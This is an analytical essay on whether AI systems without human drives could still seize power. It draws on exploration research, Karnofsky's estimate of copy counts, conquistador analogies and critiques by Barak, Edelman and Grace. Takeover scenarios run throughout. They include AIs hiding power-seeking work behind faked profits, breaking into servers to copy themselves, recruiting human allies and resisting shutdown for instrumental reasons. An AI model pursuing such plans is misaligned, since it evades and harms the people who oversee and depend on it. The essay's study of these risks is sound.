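Suppose option A pays 10 for sure, while option B pays 40 with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise nothing, so it pays 8 on average. Someone who knows only this should choose A. If they can learn B's result before choosing, they will take the 40 from B one time in five and the 10 from A the other four times. Their expected payoff is then (0.2 × 40) + (0.8 × 10) = 16, so the information is worth 16 − 10 = 6.

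If the same knowledge serves five such choices, it is worth 30, so an agent should pay 20 for it if it faces the choice five times but not if it faces the choice only once. An agent with a long future can therefore look more curious than one with a short future, even if neither feels anything. Information that could not change any decision is worth nothing, so there would be no point in finding out what B paid if it could never pay more than 9.

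Often the only way to learn about an option is to try it. An agent then has to divide its time between exploring, which means trying options to learn about them, and exploiting, which means using the best option it knows. Suppose B gives the same result every time, but the agent can only learn that result by trying B. If the agent gets to choose five times and tries B first, it expects 8 from that choice, 2 less than A gives. But it expects 16 from each of the other four, because by then it knows which option is better. Its expected total is 72, compared with 50 for choosing A every time. Even with two choices it should try B first, since 8 + 16 is more than the 20 it would get from choosing A twice. It should never try B for the first time on its last choice, because it could not use what it learned.

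In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent that calculated the value of exploring would try unfamiliar things early and settle down later, without needing curiosity or boredom. For example, a superintelligence that wanted only to eat tasty cheesecake might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible kind once, then eat the best one until the end of time. A human would find this unbearably dull, but the AI would not be making a mistake. They do not claim that every AI will calculate like this, but they think it is the most likely way for a superintelligence to decide what to explore, partly because it would avoid wasting effort on useless puzzles.

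Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue against people who expect a superintelligence to love discovery, beauty and fairness as humans do, and therefore to treat humanity well. They say that calculation can serve the same function as an emotion such as curiosity, and that an AI already using calculation this way would have no reason to adopt the emotion, just as people have no reason to want a drug that makes opening car doors delightful.

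Only the first of these claims matters to whether an AI could gain power. If the second is wrong and AI systems come to love discovery, they might waste some time on puzzles, but that would not make them harmless. A mind could manage without the feeling of curiosity, which is the first claim, but it does not follow that any existing AI has another way of doing what curiosity does.

### Discoveries that nobody could foresee

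The calculation in the example is easy because the options, payoffs and odds are already listed, but a real investigator seldom has such a list. The textbook formula adds up the benefits of each possible answer, so it cannot be applied directly to a discovery that nobody has imagined. Calculating also takes time, and a limited mind cannot work out the value of investigating every oddity it meets, whereas a feeling of curiosity is quick and needs no list.

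Yudkowsky and Soares raise this difficulty themselves, with the example of someone who notices an odd patch of ground, has no reason to think it important, digs anyway and finds treasure. They answer that an AI could study past cases in which idle investigation proved useful and derive a policy from them. It might always investigate strange noises in the house, but dig up discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort. It would not need to foresee the treasure, only to know that digging in such places has been worth the effort on average.

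This answer is reasonable, just as an insurer can set a sensible premium without foreseeing which house will burn down. But the approach works only if new situations resemble old ones, and an AI competing for power might often face situations with no precedent. Human curiosity has the same limitation, since evolution shaped it long before science existed. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that the mathematics of lightning often bores students, though it is far more useful than stories about Thor. Every limited mind therefore has trouble with unforeseeable discoveries, whether or not it has a drive to explore.

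Another objection is that pursuing a goal directly can prevent an agent from reaching it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the trap. To escape, a person has to push them together first, which seems to make things worse.

They tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze, using an evolutionary method that repeatedly altered the small neural networks steering the robot and kept the best ones. In one version, the best networks were those whose robots finished closest to the goal. The other version, called novelty search, ignored the goal and favoured robots that finished far from where earlier robots had finished. It scored the novelty ρ of a finishing point x by its average distance from the k nearest earlier points, μ₁ to μₖ:

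ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

The mazes had dead ends close to the goal, which trapped the search that rewarded closeness. The table shows how many attempts succeeded. Its last row comes from a later experiment in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017).

| Maze | Search for the goal | Search for novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
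| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Most misleading maze in the later experiment | 0 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many trials as rewarding closeness to the goal, an average of 18,274 compared with 56,334. In the hard maze, choosing networks at random succeeded 4 times in 40, and rewarding closeness to the goal did no better. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) suggests that searching for a fixed objective may limit what machine learning as a whole can achieve.

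These results count against always judging each step by how much closer it brings an agent to its goal. They do not show that an agent needs a curious temperament, because novelty search consists of measuring distances and averaging them. A single-minded AI could choose to use it and ignore its goal for the next thousand attempts, provided it had learned that this works in misleading mazes and recognised that it was in one.

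Lehman and Stanley describe novelty search as "not a panacea", and the row with the missing walls shows one of its limits. When robots could wander off into empty space, they could always find somewhere new to stop without learning anything about the maze. Much of the real world is open in this way. Novelty search also depends on a sensible definition of what counts as new. When Lehman and Stanley treated all robots at the same distance from the goal as alike, it solved the hard maze only 11 times in 40.

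### Programs with a curiosity reward

Researchers have also built something like curiosity into programs and measured whether it helped. Much of this work used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, to train programs on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult video game from the 1980s. A player has to make hundreds of correct moves between rewards, so a program that moves at random almost never learns which moves are good.

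In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues gave a game-playing program an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. One neural network turned each screen into numbers in a fixed but random way, and a second network learned to predict those numbers. It predicted badly on screens unlike those it had seen, so the size of its error measured novelty. The program scored 8,152 points with this bonus, compared with 2,497 for the same learning method without it and 4,753 for an average human. A program rewarded only with the curiosity bonus, and not with the game's own points, still found more than half of the first level's rooms.

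The bonus did not help in another game, *Pitfall!*, where the program scored −3 and the average human 6,464. An earlier kind of bonus rewarded a program for failing to predict what would happen next. Its well-known flaw was that a program could get stuck watching a television showing static, because static is unpredictable. Burda and colleagues saw a similar problem when such a program kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game's built-in randomness made it impossible to predict which room it would end up in, and the program scored only 400 points.

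Later work made the bonuses look less important. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) added several of them to a different learning method and found no significant improvement on *Montezuma's Revenge* or other games that are hard to explore. On easier games, programs with the bonuses sometimes did worse than one that explored only by making an occasional random move.

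The breakthrough came from a program that recorded the places it had reached, returned to one of them, and explored from there (*Go-Explore*, 2019).

| Method | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall!* |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, an early game-playing program | 0 | −286 |
| Curiosity bonus, 2018 | 8,152 | −3 |
| Go-Explore, 2019 | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| Go-Explore, 2020 | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 |

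The *Montezuma's Revenge* score from *First return, then explore* (2020) is above the human world record of 1.2 million. Designers helped the two Go-Explore programs in the table by choosing which facts about the game they tracked, such as the room number. A player can also go back and retry a game as often as necessary, whereas a failed burglary or coup usually alerts the other side. Still, the scores show that an artificial drive isn't enough for good exploration and isn't always the best way to get it.

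One reader of Soares's post argued that a superintelligence could produce curious behaviour by planning, but that a drive to explore is a very effective way for a system to become that clever in the first place. Another replied that a large fleet of AI agents could explore even if none of them were curious. Each agent could stubbornly pursue one hypothesis, and the whole fleet could learn from the result. If 20 agents each tried a different option with an independent 20 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 99 per cent of the time. The same reader pointed out that AI systems can also learn from the huge record of human curiosity and its results, including many videos of people attempting foolish stunts.

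### How well language models explore

The critic has better evidence on the separate question of whether today's AI agents do what curiosity would lead a person to do. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) placed complete solutions to tasks where the agents would come across them, for example in a file named as the solution, and recorded whether the agents used them.

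| Type of task | Runs in which the agent found the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Working at a computer's command line | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Repairing software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday tasks in simulated apps | Over 90% | Under 7% |

The agents did not leave solutions unused out of caution or honour. A second model read the reasoning of two of the agents in the runs where they left a solution alone, and found no case of an agent suspecting a trap. According to Engländer and colleagues, the agents typically carried on as if they had seen nothing. Letting one model reason for longer raised the share of discovered solutions it used on command-line tasks from 18 to 46 per cent, and giving agents fewer tools also helped. But even with the best settings, agents left most solutions unused, and three attempts to train a model to make use of them failed.

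An AI that overlooks a file labelled as the answer would probably also overlook an unlocked door or a hint that an ally had changed sides. This weakness is more serious than lacking a feeling, because it could hurt an AI in almost any way it might try to gain power.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments from seven collections of chemical and biological data with known results. The models wrote about exploring in 92 per cent of their recorded reasoning, yet they kept choosing candidates similar to those they had already tested. They beat the best statistical method on two of the seven collections, but on average no model did better than the statistical methods.

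One of those methods implements calculated curiosity with a simple formula. It scores each candidate by adding twice the prediction's uncertainty to the predicted result, then tests the candidates with the highest scores. Suppose one chemical reaction has a predicted yield of 60 with an uncertainty of 5, and another has a predicted yield of 50 with an uncertainty of 15. The first scores 70 and the second 80, so the method tests the second, even though its predicted yield is lower.

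When Akke and colleagues gave the models a tool that made such calculations, it closed about half the gap between the models and the statistical methods in how much they sought out uncertain candidates. Letting the models use the list of earlier results only through the tool closed most of the remaining gap. But this did not clearly improve the results of the search, and telling the models to explore changed nothing. The models seem to lack the skill to explore rather than the drive, and a fairly simple tool can supply part of that skill.

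A similar weakness appears when models choose whom to rely on. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 chances to delegate work to one of two partners, one better than the other. A standard statistical rule tried both repeatedly before mostly settling on the better one. The language models usually settled on one partner within a few rounds, often the worse one, and never switched. An AI that chose human allies this way would be easy to betray because it would tend to stick with unreliable ones.

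The names of options can also mislead the models. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that models explore less when the options have informative names, which helps when the names match the rewards but severely hurts their performance when they don't. A defender might exploit this weakness by giving decoys attractive names, although nobody in that experiment was trying to deceive the models.

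Part of the cause may be that developers reward models for finishing tasks quickly. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) concludes that agents' knowledge of their surroundings is limited more by weak incentives to explore than by poor memory. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), training a small model to complete tasks cut the share of important places and objects it discovered during free exploration from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent. If training is the cause, better training may fix the problem, but the three failed attempts suggest that how to do so is not obvious.

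Exploration is also of little use without understanding. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) used a game in which players combine things such as water and fire to make new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 combinations produce anything, so a player combining things at random succeeds about once in 75 attempts. *CausalGame* (2026) tested 30 models in games with hidden causes. A player using the best possible strategy survives about 82 per cent of the time. All the leading models survived significantly less often, and simple programs that explored without reasoning about causes could not win.

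These studies support the premise that AI agents lack curiosity, but only as a claim about the behaviour of the models tested. Some of those models were small, and none named here is as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The premise that dominance requires curious behaviour also looks plausible, because an AI that never noticed anything unexpected would have trouble outwitting people who were trying to surprise it. But the amount required depends on the route to dominance. Inventing a new weapon takes a great deal of exploration, whereas buying up companies by well-known methods takes much less. People or statistical tools could also do some of the exploring, as long as the AI acted on what they found.

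### Emotion, consciousness and the will to survive

The same approach works for other human drives. One asks what the drive does for people, and then whether something else could do it.

Boredom makes people give up on things that aren't working, which some AI agents fail to do. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failures by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found that in 13 of them the agent kept repeating invalid actions after being told that they had failed. A programmer could prevent much of this with a counter that blocked an action after its third failure, so an AI can lack a useful behavior that humans get from an emotion and still not need the emotion to acquire it.

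People learn from pain to avoid what hurt them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could learn the same lesson by lowering its estimate of how well an action works, and they point out that the chess program Stockfish beats the best humans without joy or sadness. Chess is an easy case because every game ends with a clear result, whereas an AI in politics would often be unsure whether it was winning. That is because political situations are hard to judge, not because the AI lacks feelings, and people's feelings can mislead them about such situations too.

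Anger makes a person's threats credible, because somebody in a rage may carry them out even at a loss. A calculating AI without anger would have to make its threats credible in another way, perhaps by building a reputation for always carrying them out. That would take time, so the AI might be at some disadvantage in its first few confrontations.

Consciousness is harder to assess because critics seldom specify what it does. A critic who says it does a particular job, such as combining information from different senses, has to show that no unconscious process could do that job. If consciousness does nothing, an AI without it is no weaker. If a critic argues instead that consciousness always accompanies high intelligence, it follows that an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would be conscious too.

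The will to survive keeps people out of danger. Soares cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. An AI whose goal is to fetch coffee can reject any plan that involves walking in front of a truck because the plan would end with no coffee, even if the AI has no fear of death.

Unlike a survival instinct, a desire to survive as a means to a goal lasts only as long as the AI is useful to that goal. An AI with a task that takes an hour has little reason to resist being turned off the next day, and one that expects a copy to finish its task has little reason to protect itself at all. This makes some AI systems less likely to seize power for their own sake. But an AI that regards itself as replaceable could take risks that would frighten a human conspirator into giving up.

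## Whether numbers, speed and strategic skill make up for missing abilities

A company that has trained an AI can run the same program on as many computers as it can afford, whereas every new human expert has to learn the job from scratch. An AI might therefore make up for missing abilities with a huge number of copies. It might also think faster or plan better than people. Whether these advantages would be enough depends on which ability is missing and what the AI's opponents can do.

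### Karnofsky's count of copies

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AIs with no more than human abilities could defeat humanity by rivalling it in numbers and resources. He reasons that training such an AI takes vastly more computing power than running one copy, so a company that has just finished training one already has the hardware to run a great many copies.

Karnofsky's figures are based on a report by Cotra on how much computing human-level AI might need. He measures computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing used for training could run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years. If training took a year, the same hardware could run about 317 million copies at once for the following year.

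Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so the copies would equal about 6 per cent of it. He gives a range of 5 to 10 per cent, which is over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. He expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it.

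These figures are assumptions about an AI that arrives around 2036, not measurements of any existing model. The computing power assumed for running each copy is a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. With the central estimate and the same training run, the hardware would run only about 32 million copies, less than 1 per cent of the working-age population. Karnofsky replies that using the report's central estimates throughout would give more copies, but doing so would also mean assuming a much larger training run and a later date.

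An AI that reaches human level only by reasoning at great length or checking its work many times could also need more computing power per copy. If each copy needed 100 times as much as Karnofsky assumes, there would be about 3 million copies. That is still more than the number of people in the US armed forces, but no longer close to the size of humanity's workforce. The calculation also leaves out memory, which limits how many copies a machine can hold, and other uses the owner has for the hardware, such as training the next model.

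Not every copy would be trying to seize power. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that the danger depends on how much of the new mental work serves the AIs' own goals, and how much of that goes into seizing power. If 1 per cent of the work of 317 million copies went into seizing power, that would equal about 3 million copies working on it full time. The AIs would have to hide this work from the people paying for the computers. Karnofsky suggests they might exploit security holes to make it look as if all the copies were earning profits for the company.

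He doubts that strictly limiting the number of AIs would remove the danger, since the computers that could run more of them would still exist. A single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then recruit some human allies and rent more servers with the money it earned. To outsiders, the operation might look like an ordinary trading firm. But the AI would start with a handful of copies rather than hundreds of millions, so it would have to grow for a long time without anyone stopping it.

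### What more copies and more speed can replace

An AI can make up for a shortage of labour by copying itself. If it needs 10,000 more programmers and has the hardware, it can start 10,000 more copies, all of which will already know the job. Making many attempts can also compensate for low reliability on tasks where only one attempt has to succeed. This works well for finding a flaw in a program, because the AI can test each idea privately and see immediately whether it works. But if it tried to bribe many officials, one of the first few to refuse would probably call the police.

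Running more copies of a model does not make up for an ability that every copy lacks. If the model cannot solve 30 per cent of the problems it meets, however often it tries, a million copies will fail at the same 30 per cent. A million people would do better, because they have learned different things and tend to make different mistakes. Shared weaknesses also help defenders, since a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest.

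Copies of an AI that share a weakness could hire help or research how to build an AI without it. Research might fix a weakness such as poor judgement of distances, but if the copies cannot notice unexpected results, they will be poor researchers.

Speed has similar limits. Suppose a project takes ten months, with two spent thinking and eight spent waiting for deliveries, builders and experiments. Thinking a hundred times faster shortens it to just over eight months. An AI would gain far more from speed in hacking or financial trading, where there is little to wait for.

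More thinking time can make up for a missing skill only if the thinker has some way to learn it. A clerk who cannot read Chinese will not understand a letter written in Chinese by staring at it a hundred times longer, but the extra time might be enough if he has a dictionary and a grammar book.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Large numbers may not be necessary. In a post for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo describes three European commanders who defeated far larger powers with very small forces in the early sixteenth century.

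| Commander | Force | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, from 1519 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Capital taken in 1521, followed by Spanish rule over the region |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | The Inca empire, much bigger than the Aztec | Emperor captured at their first meeting, Spanish rule complete by 1572 |
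| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, from 1506 | Usually about 1,000 men | Several richer states, some with more cannons than he had | Strategic ports seized and held |

Kokotajlo credits these victories to technology that was better but not overwhelmingly so, and to "strategic and diplomatic cunning". The invaders knew which promises they could break, which groups they could turn against each other, and what the locals would tolerate. He guesses that this skill came from experience. Pizarro could imitate Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country much better.

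The commanders succeeded despite serious gaps. Cortés knew almost nothing about the Aztecs when he set out, and he depended on interpreters. His expedition was illegal, and partway through he had to fight a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over without miraculous weapons or irresistible powers of persuasion if its advantage in cunning over its opponents were about as large as these men's. But although the men lacked knowledge, unity and numbers, they had the common sense and practical skills of other adults, so their success is weak evidence about what a mind without those abilities could do.

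Critics object that disease explains much of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro and probably killed the emperor and his heir, which set off a civil war between two surviving sons. Kokotajlo agrees that disease helped by causing chaos, but he notes that smallpox struck the Aztecs only after their emperor was dead and Cortés had fled the capital. It also killed Cortés's local allies, and Afonso's victories involved no plague. Even if nine-tenths of an empire of 5 million had died, the survivors would have outnumbered 500 Spaniards by a thousand to one. But this comparison overstates the Spaniards' achievement, because an empire that has lost most of its people has also lost many of its commanders and much of its food supply, and may be far less than a tenth as strong as before.

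Local allies are a more serious objection to crediting the conquest to a few hundred men. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so the Spaniards were roughly 1 per cent of the army. Kokotajlo accepts this, since he expects an AI to have human allies too. It is harder to explain why the Spaniards ended up in charge. He wonders why no local ruler exploited the quarrels among the Spaniards instead, and admits that cunning is only part of the answer.

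Support from home may also help explain the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo says that Spain and Portugal contributed only a tiny share of their strength, though Afonso received more than Cortés or Pizarro. But he grants that Cortés and Pizarro may have won their audiences with the emperors by claiming to represent a powerful king. The prospect of more ships also made it riskier to wipe the Spaniards out. An AI acting against its owners would lack this kind of backing, unless people believed that other AIs would come to its aid.

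Afonso is the best case against the explanation from disease, but he conquered much less. He wanted to control trade, which required only a few ports, not the empires behind them. One of these ports, Malacca, was a city-state with a far larger population than his force, so capturing it was still remarkable. An AI might similarly aim for a few chip factories and data centres. That could give it a major strategic advantage, but far less power than ruling the world.

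Historians' evidence also makes the cases look less surprising. One military historian argues that armies in the Americas were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in the technologies that mattered most, such as horses, metal weapons and disciplined formations of pikemen. He says a Roman legion would have had many of the Spaniards' advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. He adds that no local ship in the Indian Ocean could beat a Portuguese warship. If he is right, an AI would need a bigger technological lead than Kokotajlo suggests. The question about the 500 local warriors still matters, though, because equipment alone might not have been enough.

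The conquerors' record was also more mixed than Kokotajlo suggests. He writes that Afonso completed his plan by 1513, but Afonso failed to take Aden that year and did not secure Hormuz until 1515. Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors' record was not a few successes among many failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez, who had been sent to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and only four of them came back. The cases show that a small, skilled force can sometimes defeat a far larger one, but not how often.

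### Whether better planning keeps paying off

Kokotajlo's argument relies on an AI being the better strategist. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that greater intelligence helps much with strategy. They argue that people can judge the result of a short-term goal, such as designing a bridge, on its own merits, but that nobody can confidently judge the strategy for a long-term goal, such as running a company for ten years, until it has played out. They expect AI to surpass people at many short-term tasks, including software engineering and hacking, but to have a much smaller advantage in long-term ones.

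Their main reason is that the world is hard to predict. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple one for a few days ahead, but for next month both do little better than the seasonal average. The same should hold for politics and business, where success depends on many unpredictable people. Beyond some point, extra intelligence would not help, and an elaborate plan with a branch for every countermove would work no better than a sensible rule of thumb.

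As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite a study by Dal Bó and colleagues that used the Swedish army's entrance tests. The table shows men's average cognitive scores (in standard deviations above the mean) and average yearly earnings in several occupations.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Earnings in Swedish kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568,000 |
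| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | +0.4 | 675,000 |

Barak and Edelman argue that processing information quickly is not the key to leadership. If it were, companies and countries would choose leaders from the top 0.1 per cent in that ability. The heads of large companies score lower than doctors but earn three times as much.

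This evidence is weaker than it looks. Leaders' scores rise steadily with the size of the company, which suggests that intelligence brings some advantage. Leaders also need ambition, contacts and luck, so the cleverest people would not hold all the top jobs even if intelligence were very valuable. And a test that one person takes alone is a poor guide to what an agent could do if it can read every document in a company and have thousands of copies study different parts of a problem.

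The argument from unpredictability has limits too. A strategist only needs to predict a little better than the opponent. A general who knows the weather one day further ahead may win the battle, even if neither side can forecast next month. Some long-term aims also require little prediction. Money, allies and better technology are useful in almost any future, so an AI could spend years collecting them before deciding how to use them. Barak has answered that the predictable part of the future tends to follow simple rules, which people can use as well. This is a good reply about choosing aims, but an AI could still be better at achieving them, just as people who know that money is useful differ greatly in how much they make.

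Barak and Edelman also expect AI to be hard to train for long-term goals. Suppose a program gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It will reach the reward about 36 per cent of the time if the task has 20 steps, but only about once in 28,000 attempts if it has 200. When they wrote, this kind of training had succeeded mainly in games, where a program can go back and try again. Developers have since used it widely to train language models on tasks such as programming, so that part of the essay is out of date. But they still cannot run a company's ten-year strategy thousands of times to see which version works best.

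If Barak and Edelman are right that superhuman long-term planning brings little advantage, then an AI that planned only as well as an ordinary executive would be at less of a disadvantage. A critic who accepts their argument cannot easily claim that AI is harmless because it lacks superhuman strategy. An AI would have to win through something else, such as numbers, speed or skill at shorter tasks.

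### Individual intelligence and accumulated culture

Grace, who ran the reading group on Bostrom's book, questions whether individual intelligence made humans powerful, and writes that humans without their culture "are much like other animals". She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what millions of people discovered and passed on, and from banks, markets and communications that let strangers cooperate.

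An AI slightly cleverer than any person should therefore not be able to invent technology slightly better than humanity's. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace allows an exception for problems that depend on the single best mind. If nobody can solve harder problems than the best mathematicians can, an AI slightly better than them would surpass the whole of society at solving such problems.

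She also doubts that intelligence reliably beats other advantages. By rough estimates, Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not control them. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty all help people gain power, and AI systems may have little of these. If an AI's wages go to its owner, even excellent work may not give the AI any power.

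One objection is that people differ too little in intelligence for such comparisons to show what a much larger gap would do. Grace responds that in chess, the gap between the best and worst human players may be as large as the gap between amateur and random play. But Elo ratings, which measure chess skill, do not apply to politics, and a comparison of two people is weak evidence of how one person would fare against millions of coordinated copies.

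Grace's argument is therefore strong against a lone genius but much weaker against Karnofsky's population of AIs. If power comes from many minds sharing what they learn, as Grace argues, then hundreds of millions of copies that can exchange discoveries instantly have that source of power. Grace accepts that a large set of AIs might achieve what one could not, and guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. They would still lack whatever people learn from living in a society and never write down. A new society of AIs also could not quickly replace roads, factories and courts, so it would need either access to the human ones or a long time to build its own.

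Grace observes that people do not generally regard corporations as a threat to human existence, even though corporations combine the work of thousands of people, pursue goals that nobody fully shares, and can do far more than any individual. Corporations are only a partial test for AI, because they consist of humans, who can refuse orders, leak documents or stop working. A company staffed entirely by copies of one AI would not have that safeguard.

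### Opponents with AI of their own

The Aztecs and Incas had no experience of opponents like Cortés and Pizarro. Japan was better prepared when an American fleet arrived in 1853 to force the country to open up. Its rulers had followed events abroad for years, and the Dutch had warned them that the fleet was coming. Japan then modernised its army and economy without falling under foreign rule. Its political unity probably helped too, but the case suggests that a skill gap shrinks when the weaker side knows what to expect.

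People facing a hostile AI would also have AI tools. Barak and Edelman argue that the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and humans who use AIs built for short-term tasks. They imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. If AI's main strength is engineering, the second company gets most of the benefit. The chief executive need not be able to devise a good plan, because checking a plan is often easier than finding one.

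Grace adds that it is easy to overstate an AI's advantage by comparing it with people as they used to be. In 2022 she wrote that an AI artist would work much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one with the tools of late 2022. She expects an independent AI to keep an advantage in rapid exchanges, where consulting a tool takes too long, but to have less of one in large, slow decisions. By that reasoning, people with AI tools would be more vulnerable in a cyberattack that lasts minutes than in a negotiation that lasts months. They would also have to trust their tools, and Barak and Edelman assume that AIs for short-term tasks will not develop long-term goals of their own.

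Among states and companies, a small lead may not bring dominance. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a dominant leader might need to be at level 30 on its scale of capability while rivals are at level 15, and gives several reasons why such a gap may never open. Catching up is easier than pushing ahead, partly because a rival can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model. A rival could also sabotage the leading project or steal its model. In 2025, the paper put AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and said that defending against the best-resourced states requires level 5.

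How much these factors matter depends on the speed of progress. Suppose rivals are always six months behind. If the leader advances one level a month, the gap stays at 6 levels, far short of the 15 in the example. If AI research speeds up and the leader advances five levels a month, the gap grows to 30 levels. The main objection the paper considers is that progress could run away like this, with each AI quickly building a better one. It replies that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of their AI, so no state would hold the advantage. That may be a good reason for a state not to race, but it is no reason to worry less about an AI acting for itself. The paper accepts that its points are not conclusive, since companies may improve their security and states may hesitate to attack.

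Karnofsky does not think a balance of power among AI users would protect people if the AIs cooperated. In that case, he argues, the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans matter, not how many companies or governments own them. He expects some warning signs, but notes that revolutions can move from quiet to open fighting very quickly once people see a chance to win together.

A balance of power therefore protects people only if enough of the AIs stay on their owners' side. Theft of a model could make states more equal in power but make this condition less likely to hold. If two rival governments ran the same stolen model, neither could use it to dominate the other, but any hidden goals it had would be present on both sides.

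## Whether general intelligence is a list of abilities

All copies of an AI share its weaknesses, so it matters whether one weakness is a sign of others. An AI that misjudges distances might be excellent at everything else, or its mistakes might be a sign that it understands very little. Which is more likely depends on what general intelligence is, and researchers disagree about that. Some equate it with success at many goals, and others with a single underlying mechanism. Still others think it is a collection of abilities, but disagree about whether it makes sense to add them up into a score.

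### Success at many goals

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed an influential definition in 2007. As Goldfeder and colleagues quote it, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter also expressed the definition as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule for choosing actions.
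- μ is one environment, such as a maze or a game, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that produces the environment.
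- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra digit, so simple environments count for most.
- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence, the weighted sum of its results.

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 digits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent with results of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 would score 0.325, while a second agent with results of 0.6, 0.6 and a perfect 1 would score about 0.256. The first agent is more intelligent by this measure, although it fails completely in the third environment.

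An agent can therefore lack an ability and still be highly intelligent, because it loses only the weight of the environments that require that ability. But this weighting makes the formula a poor guide to power, because a struggle for control of the world takes place in a single, very complicated environment. If the shortest program for our world were 1,000 bits long, its weight would be 1 divided by 2 to the power of 1,000, and an agent could fail here completely with almost no effect on its score.

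Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for an environment. Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could perform strongly in all computable environments. That is a good reason not to make a perfect score the goal of AI research, but a measure can still rank systems that all score far below perfect.

Yudkowsky and Soares also define intelligence by what it achieves, and in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book, they compare it to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles work very differently inside, but all turn some other form of energy into motion. In the same way, anything that does the work of intelligence is intelligent, whatever it is made of. They divide this work into predicting what will happen and steering events towards a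 goal. The stock market predicts share prices better than almost any individual, and Stockfish steers chess games towards checkmate, though neither is much like a brain.

Prediction is easier to score than steering, but the scoring rule must reward honesty. Suppose developers reward an AI in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. If it is 80 per cent sure that the sky will be blue, it earns 0.68 on average by reporting its real probabilities and 0.8 by claiming to be certain, so it learns to exaggerate. Under a rule based on the logarithm of the probability, it scores best on average by reporting its real probabilities. Steering has no such neutral score, because two opposing generals may be equally skilled but want opposite results.

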